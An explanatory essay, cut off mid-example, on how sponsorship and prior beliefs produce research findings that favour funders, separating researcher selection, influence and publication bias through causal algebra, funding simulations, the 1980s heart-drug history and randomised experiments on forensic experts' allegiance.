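# Selection or Influence: Why Research Results Agree with Sponsors and with Researchers' Beliefs

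## What a link between funders and findings can mean

Much research is funded by someone with a stake in the result. Drug companies pay for trials of their own drugs, food companies pay for nutrition studies, and technology companies pay for research into what their platforms do to users. When reviewers compare studies of the same question by who paid for them, the sponsored studies tend to favour the sponsor more often than the others do. This difference is usually called the sponsorship effect or the funding effect. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) cites four reviews of medical research that found it. Researchers with strong political or theoretical views face a similar complaint, that their results match what they already believed.

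People can easily mistake a link between funding and findings for evidence of one particular cause. Sheldon Krimsky, who studied conflicts of interest in science at Tufts University, defined the funding effect in *Combating the Funding Effect in Science* (2010) as an outcome in which commercial sponsorship "influences its findings", which includes the cause in the definition. In *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012), he instead called the effect a symptom that several factors could produce, and warned social scientists against taking bias as their default hypothesis. The later usage is better because a sponsorship effect is a difference between two groups of studies, and at least four processes can produce it.

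### The rival explanations

Sponsor selection is a sponsor's choice of researchers, methods or products that were already likely to give favourable results. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner 2017) gives an example from heart medicine around 1980. Irregular heartbeats precede most heart attacks, so many cardiologists hoped that drugs which suppress the irregularity would save lives. To test this, Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which takes years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured whether the heartbeat became more regular, which takes days or weeks and makes a drug look good sooner. The companies went to Morganroth and Winkle. A large randomised trial eventually showed that the drugs raised the risk of death. Morganroth had recommended the same methods before the industry paid him, so the money had not changed his recommendations.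 His usual methods pushed the estimate in one direction whoever paid, a tendency one can call a lean.

Researchers also self-select, meaning that they choose a field, employer, client or question according to views they already hold. A nutritionist who thinks well of the dairy industry is more likely to answer its call for proposals. There is little direct evidence on researchers' views, but there is some on which researchers work with companies. Holman (2021), in *What, Me Worry?*, reviews research in which academics were more likely to work with companies if they had once worked outside universities or if colleagues in their department already had ties to companies. Those traits are not opinions, but they make it unlikely that sponsored researchers are a random sample of their profession.

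The publication filter acts on whole studies after they are finished. Unfavourable results are published less often than favourable ones, whether because a company withholds them or because an author or editor loses interest. Companies have unusual power over what their own staff publish. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that scientists inside technology firms generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval before they publish. Publishing a study but leaving out an unfavourable outcome changes the report itself, so it belongs under the next heading.

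Influence is a change in what a given researcher reports, caused by the sponsor or by the researcher's own stake in the answer. It can occur without fraud, and even without the researcher's awareness. It can affect the study's design, for instance by leading the researcher to compare a high dose of the sponsor's drug with a low dose of a competing drug. It can also affect the choice of sample or statistical test during the analysis, and the write-up, where the researcher may draw an enthusiastic conclusion from a weak result.

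The choice of statistical threshold can determine whether a finding counts as significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe research by Meta, the owner of Facebook, which counted benefits to well-being as significant at p < 0.1. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, so a higher cut-off is more lenient.) Collaborative studies of possible harms around the 2020 US election applied strict corrections for the number of tests. One of them estimated a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. Correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, and the study treated the result as not significant, although it would have met the threshold used for benefits. Bak-Coleman and colleagues present this difference as a bias in design, and it may be one. But the well-being research was in-house and the election research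 was collaborative, so the difference could also have come from researchers with different statistical habits, without any pressure on them.

One body of work can contain all of these processes. In *Industry-Funded Science and Its Consequences for Reproducibility*, Bravo and Elliott place sponsorship bias and strategic choices of method at the level of single studies, and selection and publication bias at the level of the whole literature. The processes can also reinforce each other. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the heart drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts, which is sponsor selection. But any colleague who watched this happen also learned which findings let a researcher keep a contract, and might have written the next paper a little differently.

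### Would the same researcher have reported something else?

A funder influences a finding if the same researcher, working on the same question, would have reported something else under another funder. In the example of the unequal doses, the company selected a convenient method if the investigator has always tested at those doses, but it changed the result if the investigator would have matched the doses under a public grant. The paper could be identical word for word in both cases. An essay in Zócalo Public Square describes the heart drug case as pure selection, in which individual researchers "continued producing the research they would have produced otherwise", only more of it.

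Nobody can directly observe whether a sponsor's money changed a study's result. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the statistician Paul Holland (1986) named this difficulty the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Every unit has one potential result under a treatment and another without it, and only one of the two ever occurs. Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to some alternative. Here the alternative to the sponsor's money could be a public grant, a competitor's grant or no grant at all, in which case there may be no study. The sensible comparison is usually the same question studied with independent funding. If the sponsor's money changes the question itself, that is agenda-setting, a separate matter.

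Some notation makes the split exact. Let D = 1 for a researcher who has the sponsor's money and D = 0 for one who does not. Y(1) is the result a given researcher would report with the sponsor, and Y(0) is the result the same researcher would report without it. Score a result 1 if it favours the sponsor and 0 if it does not, so that an average is simply the share of favourable results. E means "the average of", and the vertical bar means "among". Then

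$$E[Y(1)\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=0]=E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid D=1]+\big(E[Y(0)\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=0]\big)$$

The left side is the gap in results between the sponsored and unsponsored groups, including results that are never published. On the right, the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among the sponsored is influence, or how much the sponsor changed the results of the researchers it funded. The large bracket is selection, the gap that would have existed even if both groups had worked with independent funding. It combines sponsor selection and self-selection, and separating them requires evidence about who approached whom.

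The equation is an algebraic identity. It comes from subtracting E[Y(0) | D=1] from the gap and adding it back. But nobody observes that quantity, which is the share of favourable results that sponsored researchers would have reached without sponsorship.

Angrist and Pischke, in *The Experimental Ideal*, use the same equation to ask whether hospitals make people healthier. In a 2005 American survey, people rated their own health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had recently spent a night in hospital averaged 2.79, and everyone else averaged 2.07. People who go to hospital are less healthy to begin with, and this selection makes hospitals look harmful and can hide a real benefit. Selection could also hide a sponsor's influence, so finding no sponsorship effect does not rule influence out. For example, a company that wants credibility might hire sceptics who, without pressure, would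 report favourable results 30% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest of the field. If pressure then raised the sceptics' rate to 40%, the gap between them and the rest of the field would be zero, even though influence had added ten percentage points.

### A worked example

Suppose that 40% of independent studies of a product favour it, and that all of these studies are published. The manufacturer sponsors 100 studies. Without its influence, the researchers it funds would have produced 55 favourable results, because of who they are and how they work. Its influence raises this to 60. In the equation, selection contributes 15 percentage points and influence 5.

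The publication filter then removes 14 of the 40 unfavourable sponsored studies, which leaves 60 favourable studies among the 86 published, or about 70%. A reader who compares this with the 40% for independent studies sees a gap of 30 points. When the steps are taken in this order, selection accounts for half of the gap, the publication filter for a third and influence for a sixth.

Quite different histories give the same published figures:

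| Invented history of 100 sponsored studies | Favourable if unaided | Favourable with the sponsor | Unfavourable studies left unpublished | Favourable share in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mixture above | 55 | 60 | 14 of 40 | 70% |
| Selection only | 70 | 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% |
| Influence only | 40 | 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% |
| Publication filter only | 40 | 40 | 43 of 60 | 70% |

The algebra shows why more published studies of the same kind would not help. Call the favourable share of all finished sponsored studies f, and the share of unfavourable ones that go unpublished w. The published share is then

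$$\frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-w)}$$

With f = 0.60 and w = 0.35 this comes to 0.70, as above, but many other pairs give the same result. The formula does not include the unaided share. From a complete register of trials and their results, a reader could work out w and so recover the 60%, but still could not tell whether those researchers would have reached 55%, 60% or 40% by themselves.

In real data, a study's funding can also be recorded wrongly. Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, raise the possibility that authors fail to disclose a company's money when the findings disappoint it. An unfavourable study would then be published but not counted as sponsored. They also mention that a favourable trial may appear in several papers, so that a careless count includes it more than once.

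### When the stake is a belief

Ideology fits the same scheme. Let D = 1 for a researcher who holds some political or theoretical view, and let Y(0) be what that researcher would have reported without it. Influence now means that the researcher's prior, or belief about the answer before seeing the data, affects the work. It would often do so through the specification, which is one complete set of analysis choices (variables, sample, model and test). Selection means that people with the view tend to choose fields and methods that would have given the same answer whoever used them. Editors and referees may apply the filter, or authors may do so by quietly dropping a result they find implausible.

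An experimenter can toss a coin to decide which side pays an expert, but nobody can randomly assign a person's politics. Holland counted something as a cause only if each unit could have had the other treatment, so he accepted schooling as a cause of a test score but excluded race and gender. Greiner recalls in *Causation and Manipulation* that Holland and the statistician Donald Rubin shared the motto "no causation without manipulation", although the manipulation may remain hypothetical.

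Political belief is hard to fit under this rule. People do change their minds, so it is meaningful to ask what a conservative economist would have found as a progressive, but the question is badly underspecified. A grant has a starting date, and a researcher's earlier papers can serve as a baseline. A political outlook often comes before the doctorate and may have guided the choice of supervisor, subfield and method. A comparison that holds this training fixed leaves out part of the belief's effect, while one that lets the training vary is a comparison with something close to a different person.

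Krimsky observed that a scientist's intellectual commitments usually show in published writings or public activities, whereas financial ties have traditionally been more secret. Readers can therefore take beliefs into account more easily, but knowing what a scientist believes is not enough to determine whether that belief changed the result.

### What different kinds of study can separate

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that anyone can measure these mechanisms directly, since asking drug companies about their strategies would reveal little and single cases do not generalise well. They use simulation instead. Other researchers look for a substitute for the missing Y(0). Rao (2021), in *Industry-Funded Research and Bias in Food Science*, compares papers by the same author on the same topic, one with industry funding and one without, so the author's lasting leanings do not account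 for the difference in results. Oostrom (2024) compares trials of the same pairs of drugs under different sponsors. This rules out the choice of drugs as an explanation, but different teams may have run the trials.

| Kind of study | What it can separate | What it leaves mixed or open |
|---|---|---|
| Models of honest researchers | Selection from influence, by setting influence to zero | How much of a real gap is selection |
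| Experts assigned at random to a paying side | Influence from selection | How much selection adds when clients choose their experts |
| Many teams, one dataset | Analysis choices from differences in data and from the publication filter | A researcher's belief and the training that came with it |
| AI agents given opposing beliefs | The effect of an assigned belief from self-selection | Whether human researchers respond in the same way |
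| Industry-funded and independent trials compared | The sponsorship effect from flaws that a standard quality checklist detects | Selection, influence and the publication filter |
| Same drugs, different sponsors | The choice of drug from everything that follows it | Selection of researchers and influence |
| Same author, with and without industry money | Influence from the author's lasting lean | Which of the author's projects the sponsor chose, and which results reached print |
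| Protocols compared with published papers | Changes made after the plan from choices within the plan | Whether the sponsor caused the changes |
| Company archives | Selection from influence in a documented case | How common such cases are |
| Surveys of researchers | Pressure that researchers noticed from selection | Influence that they did not notice or will not admit |

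## Models in which funding biases a field of honest researchers

Holman and Bruner simulated a field in which funding never changes any researcher's methods, to test whether sponsors could lead the whole field to the wrong answer just by choosing whom to fund. They found that sponsors could, provided that the researchers' methods differed to begin with.

### How the model works

They started from a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Researchers must choose between two treatments, A and B, without knowing how often each succeeds. In every round, each researcher tries the treatment they currently think is better, counts the successes and shares the count with colleagues. Everyone then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which raises belief in whichever hypothesis made the observed data more probable.

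Holman and Bruner let the researchers differ in productivity, from 50 to 100 trials per round at the start, and in method. Two cardiologists may both give drug B and disagree about what counts as a success. So researcher i sees the treatments succeed at personal rates, which the model draws from bell curves around the true ones:

$$p_A^i \sim N(p_A,\sigma^2),\qquad p_B^i \sim N(p_B,\sigma^2)$$

A researcher's lean is the distance between their personal rate and the true rate. The lean never changes, and colleagues accept the resulting data without adjusting for it. The spread σ measures how much methods vary across the field.

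People also come and go. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives, who copies the method of an established researcher k with probability

$$\frac{E_k}{\sum_n E_n}$$

where E is the number of trials a researcher runs per round. Someone who runs twice as many trials is twice as likely to train the newcomer.

Industry sells B, the worse treatment. It funds researcher i if

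$$p_B^i > p_B + T$$

and a funded researcher runs F extra trials per round. In the main simulations there are 20 researchers, A succeeds 50% of the time, B succeeds 45% of the time and T is 0.03. The company therefore funds anyone whose method makes B look successful more than 48% of the time. Holman and Bruner compared F = 0, 20 and 100.

Even without funding, the field often settled on B once methods varied moderately, because misleading methods could spread by chance. Funding made this more common, especially when grants were larger, even though researchers never considered grants when judging the treatments.

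In a simple example, extra data from funded researchers is not enough to make B look better than A unless those researchers also train more of the newcomers. If σ is 0.05, a figure invented for illustration, about 27% of researchers meet the 48% threshold for funding. Their methods show B succeeding 51% of the time on average, against 43% for everyone else, which produces an eight-point sponsorship effect without any influence. If every researcher tests B and the funded ones run 100 extra trials on top of an average of 75, the success rate in the pooled data rises only from 45% to about 47%, which still makes B look worse than A. But the funded researchers, who are 27% of the field, now train 47% of the newcomers, and those newcomers qualify for funding too. As their methods take over, the pooled rate moves towards 51% and B starts to look better.

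If everyone uses the same method, σ is zero and every researcher sees B succeed 45% of the time. Nobody clears the bar, so the company has nobody to fund. Beyermann (2025) accordingly argues in *Bending pharmaceutical science* that drug approval rules limit industry's power to distort research by limiting the diversity of approaches. How well this protects research depends on the approach that the rules favour. Methods in the model centre on the truth, so a uniform field is also accurate. A regulator who made everyone judge heart drugs by the regularity of the heartbeat would have made the field uniform but wrong.

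### The heart drugs

That regulator is close to the real history. Lown, who proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats might save lives, also warned that the drugs could make the irregularity worse and that most patients needed no treatment. Holman (2015), in *The Fundamental Antagonism*, estimates that limiting treatment to Lown's severe cases would have removed nearly 85% of the intended market. When the manufacturers convened a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate such drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that counting deaths was too expensive, and another argued against using Lown's grading system in research. Researchers with other views attended, but none of them were among the speakers.

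During the 1980s the heartbeat measure became the default, even among researchers without industry money. This makes bias harder to detect by comparing sponsored with unsponsored studies. If both groups use the method that sponsors favoured, their results may not differ, even though money helped to spread the method. Korf and O'Connor (2024), in *Networks and Values*, describe a general mechanism in which funding changes which results colleagues see, and the beliefs they form then affect how they judge later evidence. An independent study is therefore an imperfect substitute for the missing Y(0), since its researchers may have learned their methods from sponsored colleagues.

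The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which the US government supported, tested the drugs on people who had survived a heart attack. The investigators randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after checking that the drug suppressed their irregular beats, so the drug had already worked by that measure in every patient compared. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.5. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, a review of the interim results, notes that company databases covering more than 3,000 patients had not indicated such a danger.

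The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is disputed. Holman and Bruner, following Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine*, put it at tens or even hundreds of thousands. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, compared drug sales with American death rates from coronary disease between 1982 and 1991. They found that deaths fell steadily, even when sales peaked, and concluded that the data excluded an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year. Holman cites a 1984 paper of Anderson's as an example of industry-supported academics arguing for wider treatment. The dispute over the national toll does not affect CAST's own result.

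Holman and Bruner accept that there were conflicts of interest but deny that these, rather than selection, were the main cause. Their best evidence is that Morganroth's methods were consistent between 1978, before he worked with industry, and 1986. Winkle's case also supports their view, because he investigated the drugs' dangers while he held the contracts he later lost.

But we can't infer much about the other researchers from one who was consistent and one who was stubborn. Industry-supported academics also judged that the drugs rarely made arrhythmias worse and that the effect was seldom lethal, and nobody knows whether they would have reached the same judgment without the support. Selective publication also affected the available evidence. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 1980 trial of lorcainide, a drug of the same class, in which 9 of 49 treated patients died, compared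 with one on placebo. The investigators attributed the difference to chance, development stopped for commercial reasons, and the results weren't published until 1993.

The companies also tried to influence regulators and doctors directly. The FDA at first intended to approve flecainide for a narrow group of patients. An internal memo at its maker, 3M, called that label the "worst case scenario", and 3M persuaded the agency to widen it. Bristol-Myers promoted encainide for mild arrhythmias although the FDA had tried to get the promotional materials revised, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. Selection is well documented in this case, but whether the companies also influenced individual researchers, such as by changing what they reported, is an open question. Holman's own 2015 account, which stresses marketing and a weak regulator, fits the record better than the simpler version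 that motivates the model.

### Public money can make it worse

Holman and Bruner tested independent funding as a remedy by adding a public agency that supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials per round. They set T at 0.04 and F at 20 for this simulation. The agency made the bias worse when it counted every trial, because it rewarded researchers for work that industry had paid for.

The model's settings determine the size of this advantage. Starting productivity is spread evenly between 50 and 100, and half of the researchers without industry money pass the agency's threshold. An industry grant adds 20 trials, which is enough for anyone who started above 55 to pass, so 90% of those who receive one qualify. If the agency leaves industry-funded trials out of its count, both groups qualify at the same 50% rate, and the field reaches the right answer much more often. In the historical case,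 too, many of the industry-funded heart researchers also held grants from the National Institutes of Health.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that a real agency could not apply this rule reliably, because disclosures of industry money are seriously flawed. They also think the company in the model knows too much, because it can see each researcher's success rate before giving anyone a grant. They suspected that this knowledge produced the result.

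### A company that has to learn whom to fund

Their own model has 100 scientists, each with a fixed chance of reaching the true conclusion, drawn from a bell curve around 55%. The company wants the false conclusion and starts out ignorant. It keeps a score for funding and for not funding each scientist, and learns only from the studies it pays for. It updates the scores by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm:

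$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here s is the scientist under consideration, a is the decision to fund or not, r is the reward from the latest result, and s′ and a′ are the next scientist and decision. γ is the weight on future rewards, and α controls how far new information moves the score. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto set α at 1.05, above the usual maximum of 1, so the company overreacts to the latest result. They report that the value of α seemed to affect only the speed of convergence. Half the time the company decides at random, which stops it from committing too early to a scientist who was merely lucky.

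When the ignorant company was the only funder and methods varied widely, it could still move the field to the false conclusion, although the modelers had expected it to do badly. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random made this harder, and the company then needed methods to vary even more.

Unfunded scientists in this model produce no results, so under the industry-only condition the field sees only what the company paid for. This is harsher than Holman and Bruner's model, in which unfunded researchers continue to work and publish. But the later model has no newcomers and no training, so it shows that choosing which studies get done can be enough by itself to bias a field. Its support for lotteries is weaker. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto did not test a productivity rule, so the claim that random funding beats merit-based funding compares results from two different models.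 They recommend only that funders explore the idea, and note that most practical schemes screen proposals for quality before drawing lots.

### Real results, selectively shared

A company may not need to fund any research to mislead policy makers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models scientists who compare an established treatment that works half of the time with a new one that works slightly more often. The scientists all use the same unbiased method and share all their results. Policy makers do no research and start out sceptical of the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, based on the tobacco industry's campaigns. The propagandist passes on real results, but only those in which the new treatment did worse.

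The supply of such results depends on chance. With K scientists who each treat n patients per round, the expected number of misleading studies is

$$z=K\times P(X<n/2)$$

where X is the number of successes in one study. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and each study has ten patients, about 26% of studies will point the wrong way. Twenty scientists would hand the propagandist about five per round. With 100 patients per study the share falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 it is below one in a thousand.

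Under many parameter settings, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. Policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists. But if they listened to the same number in a larger field, they often did worse, because the propagandist had more flukes to pass on. Part of the effect came from double counting, since a policy maker could hear of the same study from both its author and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist grew weaker but the pattern remained.

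| | Holman and Bruner | Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto | Weatherall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sponsor does | Funds favourable methods | Funds scientists whose results have pleased it | Passes on favourable results |
| What the sponsor knows | Every researcher's lean | Results of studies it funded | Every scientist's results |
| Do methods differ? | Yes, and they must | Yes, and more variety helps the sponsor | No |
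| Who ends up misled | Researchers | Scientists | Policy makers |
| What helps | Public funding that ignores industry-paid trials | Random funding | Larger studies and more sources |

The remedies for one model do not work in another. Larger studies produce fewer chance findings for a propagandist to share, but they do not correct systematic bias, because more patients only make the wrong answer more precise. If all researchers use the same method, industrial selection no longer works, but a propagandist can still share results selectively.

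In all three models people take evidence at face value, which probably makes them too easy to fool. Korf and O'Connor describe an earlier simulation in which researchers could stop listening to colleagues whose data conflicted with their own beliefs, and the researchers often learned to ignore a biased source. That defence might work less well against industrial selection, where the misleading data come from many respected colleagues rather than one outlier.

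### Sufficient, but how large?

The two funding models show that selection alone can bias a field, even when every researcher in it is honest. Holman and Bruner also offer their simulations to allay the worry that funding unconsciously affected the heart researchers. The simulations cannot do that, because they assume that money has no effect on researchers' judgment, and it may have affected Morganroth's colleagues.

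Weatherall and colleagues say their model gives "how-potentially" information, meaning it is realistic enough to explore processes that could really occur. They use historical evidence to argue that such a process did occur with tobacco. Korf and O'Connor likewise treat these models as rigorous thought experiments and warn against reading them as direct predictions about real communities.

The models also can't establish how much of any real sponsorship effect is due to selection, because that depends on quantities the modellers chose rather than measured. The spread of methods, σ, matters most. In the example above, a σ of 0.05 produced a gap of eight points between funded and unfunded researchers. With a σ of 0.02, the gap shrinks to about four points, and only 7% of researchers meet the company's threshold. Their methods show B succeeding 49% of the time on average, so even a field made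 up entirely of them would tend to choose the right treatment.

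## Experiments that assign experts to a paying side at random

A simulation can exclude influence by assuming that researchers are honest. Psychologists who study expert witnesses have instead removed selection by assigning experts to a paying side at random, so any difference left between the two sides must come from influence.

They started with a puzzle from American courts. Twenty states, by the count in the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, can confine a sex offender in a mental hospital after his prison sentence ends if they consider him likely to offend again. The prosecution and the defence often hire their own psychologists, who score the same man on the same standard instruments. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues collected scores for psychopathy from 23 such trials in Texas. According to Short (2024), in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial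 Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*, the prosecution's experts gave higher scores, with d = 1.03. The statistic d is the gap between two averages, measured against the ordinary spread of scores:

$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{prosecution}}-\bar{x}_{\text{defence}}}{s}$$

Here x̄ is a group's average score and s is the standard deviation within the groups.

Experts tend to reach findings that suit the side that hired them, which is known as adversarial allegiance. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, gave two possible explanations. Lawyers may choose experts whose existing attitudes favour their side, or experts may shift towards a side once it has hired them. The trial records could not show which process produced the allegiance.

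### A consultation that was really an experiment

For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues deceived practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. They offered free training on two risk instruments to anyone who would come back later to score case files. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 118 people from 15 states signed up and 108 returned about three weeks later. The experts expected to do a paid consultation, for which they received $400.

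Each expert first spent 15 minutes with a supposed attorney, a retired lawyer working with the researchers. He told half of them, chosen at random, that he worked for the prosecution, and the other half that he worked for the defence. He remarked to the defence group that "not every sex offender really poses a high risk of reoffending". He told the prosecution group that the offenders brought to trial were a select group, more likely than others to reoffend. He hinted to both groups that there might be more work.

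The experts then scored identical files, which contained real court and prison records and an invented interview transcript. Besides the three main cases, the researchers included a fourth offender, with a very low psychopathy score, to see whether the gap would shrink when scores had little room to fall, and it shrank somewhat. Only four participants guessed that the consultation was a sham, and the researchers discarded their data.

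| | Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert scores | Traits, including whether the offender is glib or superficially charming | Mostly facts on record, such as age and earlier convictions |
| Highest possible score | 40 | 12 |
| Gap between the sides (d) | 0.55 to 0.85 where significant | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Cases with a significant gap | The three main cases | One of four |
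| Pairs of opposing experts with the prosecution's more than two standard errors higher | 29% | 18 to 20% |

Prosecution experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than defence experts did. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert gives a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

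PCL-R scores probably moved more because scoring the PCL-R takes more judgement. Two people who read the same transcript are more likely to disagree honestly about whether a man is charming than about his age, and a slight wish to help one side can decide how they rate his charm. But with a more mechanical score, experts may just use their discretion elsewhere. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, describe field research by Chevalier and colleagues in which the way experts reported and interpreted Static-99R scores varied with the side that usually hired them.

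The last row of the table is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should make the prosecution expert's PCL-R score more than six points higher in fewer than 3% of pairs. That figure assumes that experts score as consistently as the instrument's published error suggests, but these experts were less consistent, even when they were on the same side. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a forensic psychologist's review of the experiment, reports that scores for one case ranged from about 12 to 35 among prosecution experts and 17 to 34 among defence experts.

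A three-point gap and an effect size (d) of 0.7, the middle of the reported range, imply a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. If scores are normally distributed, the prosecution's expert would then score more than six points higher than the defense's in 31% of pairs, close to the 29% observed. With no average gap and the same spread, the figure would still be 16%, so about half of these large disagreements would probably have occurred without any influence. Some evaluators also leaned toward higher scores than others in every case. A lawyer who knew the experts' records could use these differences to choose a favorable one.

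### What the coin toss settles

Because the experts were assigned to sides at random, the two groups should have scored alike on average if they had worked for the same side. The selection term in the earlier equation is therefore zero, apart from chance differences, and the gap between their scores estimates influence. The groups also held similar attitudes to the commitment laws. The ten people who failed to return had not yet met the attorney, so they weren't avoiding a side they disliked.

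However, the experiment had no neutral group, so the three-point gap between prosecution and defence experts does not show how much each side contributed. Short describes a Canadian study of 261 sentencing decisions in which the researchers, Adams and Jung, also scored the offenders to provide a benchmark. More of the prosecution's experts gave higher scores than the researchers did, but there were too few defence experts to draw a conclusion about them, and the study did not assign experts to sides at random.

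The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the conversation with the attorney. He represented a paying client, hinted at future fees, encouraged the experts to feel part of a team and made a claim about the offenders. If prosecutors do bring only the most dangerous men to trial, that is relevant evidence about risk, although the scoring rules don't take it into account.

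Murrie and colleagues concluded that there was allegiance among "some" experts. Many experts showed no sign of shifting, and the result was not due to a few extreme scorers. The researchers found no traits that predicted who was susceptible. The overlap between the groups doesn't show that most experts resisted, because each expert scored a given file only once, for one side. If every expert had moved by a point and a half towards their own side, the groups would still have overlapped widely.

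A fingerprint experiment came closer to observing both results from the same person. *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice* (Wong, Aharoni and colleagues, 2015) describes how Dror and colleagues gave examiners prints they had already assessed, without telling them so. This time a confederate suggested that the match was known to be false, and most examiners changed their answer from "match" to "no match". This shows that context can change an expert's judgement of identical evidence, but the context was a colleague's remark, not a client.

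The experts' assessments of themselves did little to identify who had shifted. Murrie and Boccaccini wrote in a project report on Grantome that participants in follow-up surveys agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought themselves relatively free of it. Those in the public sector thought private practitioners were the most vulnerable.

### Experts who choose their side

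Experts in the 2013 experiment did not choose their side, but in practice experts can turn work down. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked whether experts' opinions affect which work they accept. She mailed a survey to 962 American forensic psychologists and analysed responses from the 206 who practised where the death penalty existed and answered every question about whose referrals they would take. A 15-item scale measured their support for the death penalty from 1 to 9.

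| Whose capital cases the psychologist would take | Number | Average support for the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Defence only, or defence and court | 18 | 2.04 |
| Prosecution only, or prosecution and court | 0 | – |
| Court only | 6 | 3.24 |
| Prosecution, defence and court | 140 | 3.33 |
| None | 42 | 2.69 |

Strong opponents of the death penalty were more likely to work only for the defence or to avoid capital cases. For each additional point of support for the death penalty, the odds of accepting work from all three sources, rather than rejecting only the prosecution, were about 3.5 times as high. There was no matching group of committed supporters. Even the psychologists who would work for anyone leaned against the death penalty on average.

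This self-selection makes little difference to the pool of experts available to each side. The prosecution could draw on the 140 who would accept all three sources, whose average score was 3.33. The defence could also draw on the 18 who rejected the prosecution, which brings its average to 3.18, a difference of 0.15 on a nine-point scale. Lawyers could widen this gap a great deal by choosing within the pool, but Neal did not study whom they hire.

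Her survey also measured whether psychologists said they would take cases, not whether they took them. A psychologist who opposes executions may still accept a well-paid referral, and one who would rather work for prosecutors may not want to admit it. The attitude questions came in the same packet as the referral questions, so respondents may have adjusted some answers to fit others. Neal did not ask whether they had ever declined a case because of who was asking, or measure whether their attitudes changed their findings. The survey is therefore evidence that experts select their side, but not that this selection affects their testimony.

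Experts can also choose cases based on the evidence. McAuliff and Arter randomly assigned experts to the prosecution or the defence and gave them a police interview with an alleged child victim, in which the questioning was either highly suggestive or not. According to Short, prosecution experts were more willing to testify when the interview was less suggestive, and defence experts were more willing when it was more suggestive. This could be honest, since an expert who would have to contradict the client may decline to testify. But if only willing experts testify, the court will hear experts who usually agree with the side that called them. McAuliff and Arter also found that prosecution experts wrote a higher proportion of statements favouring the prosecution than defence experts did (d = 0.84), so declining unsuitable cases doesn't fully explain why experts agree with the side that hired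 them.

### Hiding the paying side from the expert

If experts shift towards whoever hires them, one remedy is to hide the client's identity from them. Robertson, a law professor, proposed this in *Blind Expertise* (2010). As Wong and colleagues describe his plan, a body such as a scientific association would pick an expert at random from a roster and handle all communication. The client then couldn't choose an expert who already leaned its way, and the expert wouldn't know which side to favour.

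Blinding experts to which side is paying them does not prevent selective disclosure. A litigant may keep an unfavourable opinion private, much as a sponsor may leave an unfavourable study unpublished. In *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, Robertson discusses "expert mining", in which a litigant consults several experts and discloses only the best opinion. Suppose that each blinded expert has an independent 40% chance of favouring the litigant. A litigant who consults five experts then has a 92% chance of getting at least one favourable opinion. Blinding therefore needs a limit on the number of consultations, or a rule that litigants disclose that number.

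Evidence from working experts suggests that blinding could matter, but it doesn't separate selection from influence. Wong and colleagues cite a study in which Gitlin and colleagues compared readings of chest X-rays from asbestos cases. Physicians hired by plaintiffs found signs of exposure far more often than blinded radiologists did. The two groups were different people, so the difference may have arisen because lawyers hired physicians who already tended to see asbestos damage.

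Wong and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, ran a randomised test. They recruited members of scientific societies online and told them that they were advising the prosecution or the defence, or did not tell them which. The 580 who completed the questionnaire had to estimate the probability that a defendant had used a stairwell. Ten per cent of the people in the building had used it. Recognition software correctly flagged 99% of those people and wrongly flagged 11% of the others, and it had flagged the defendant. The correct answer is

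$$\frac{0.10\times0.99}{0.10\times0.99+0.90\times0.11}=0.50$$

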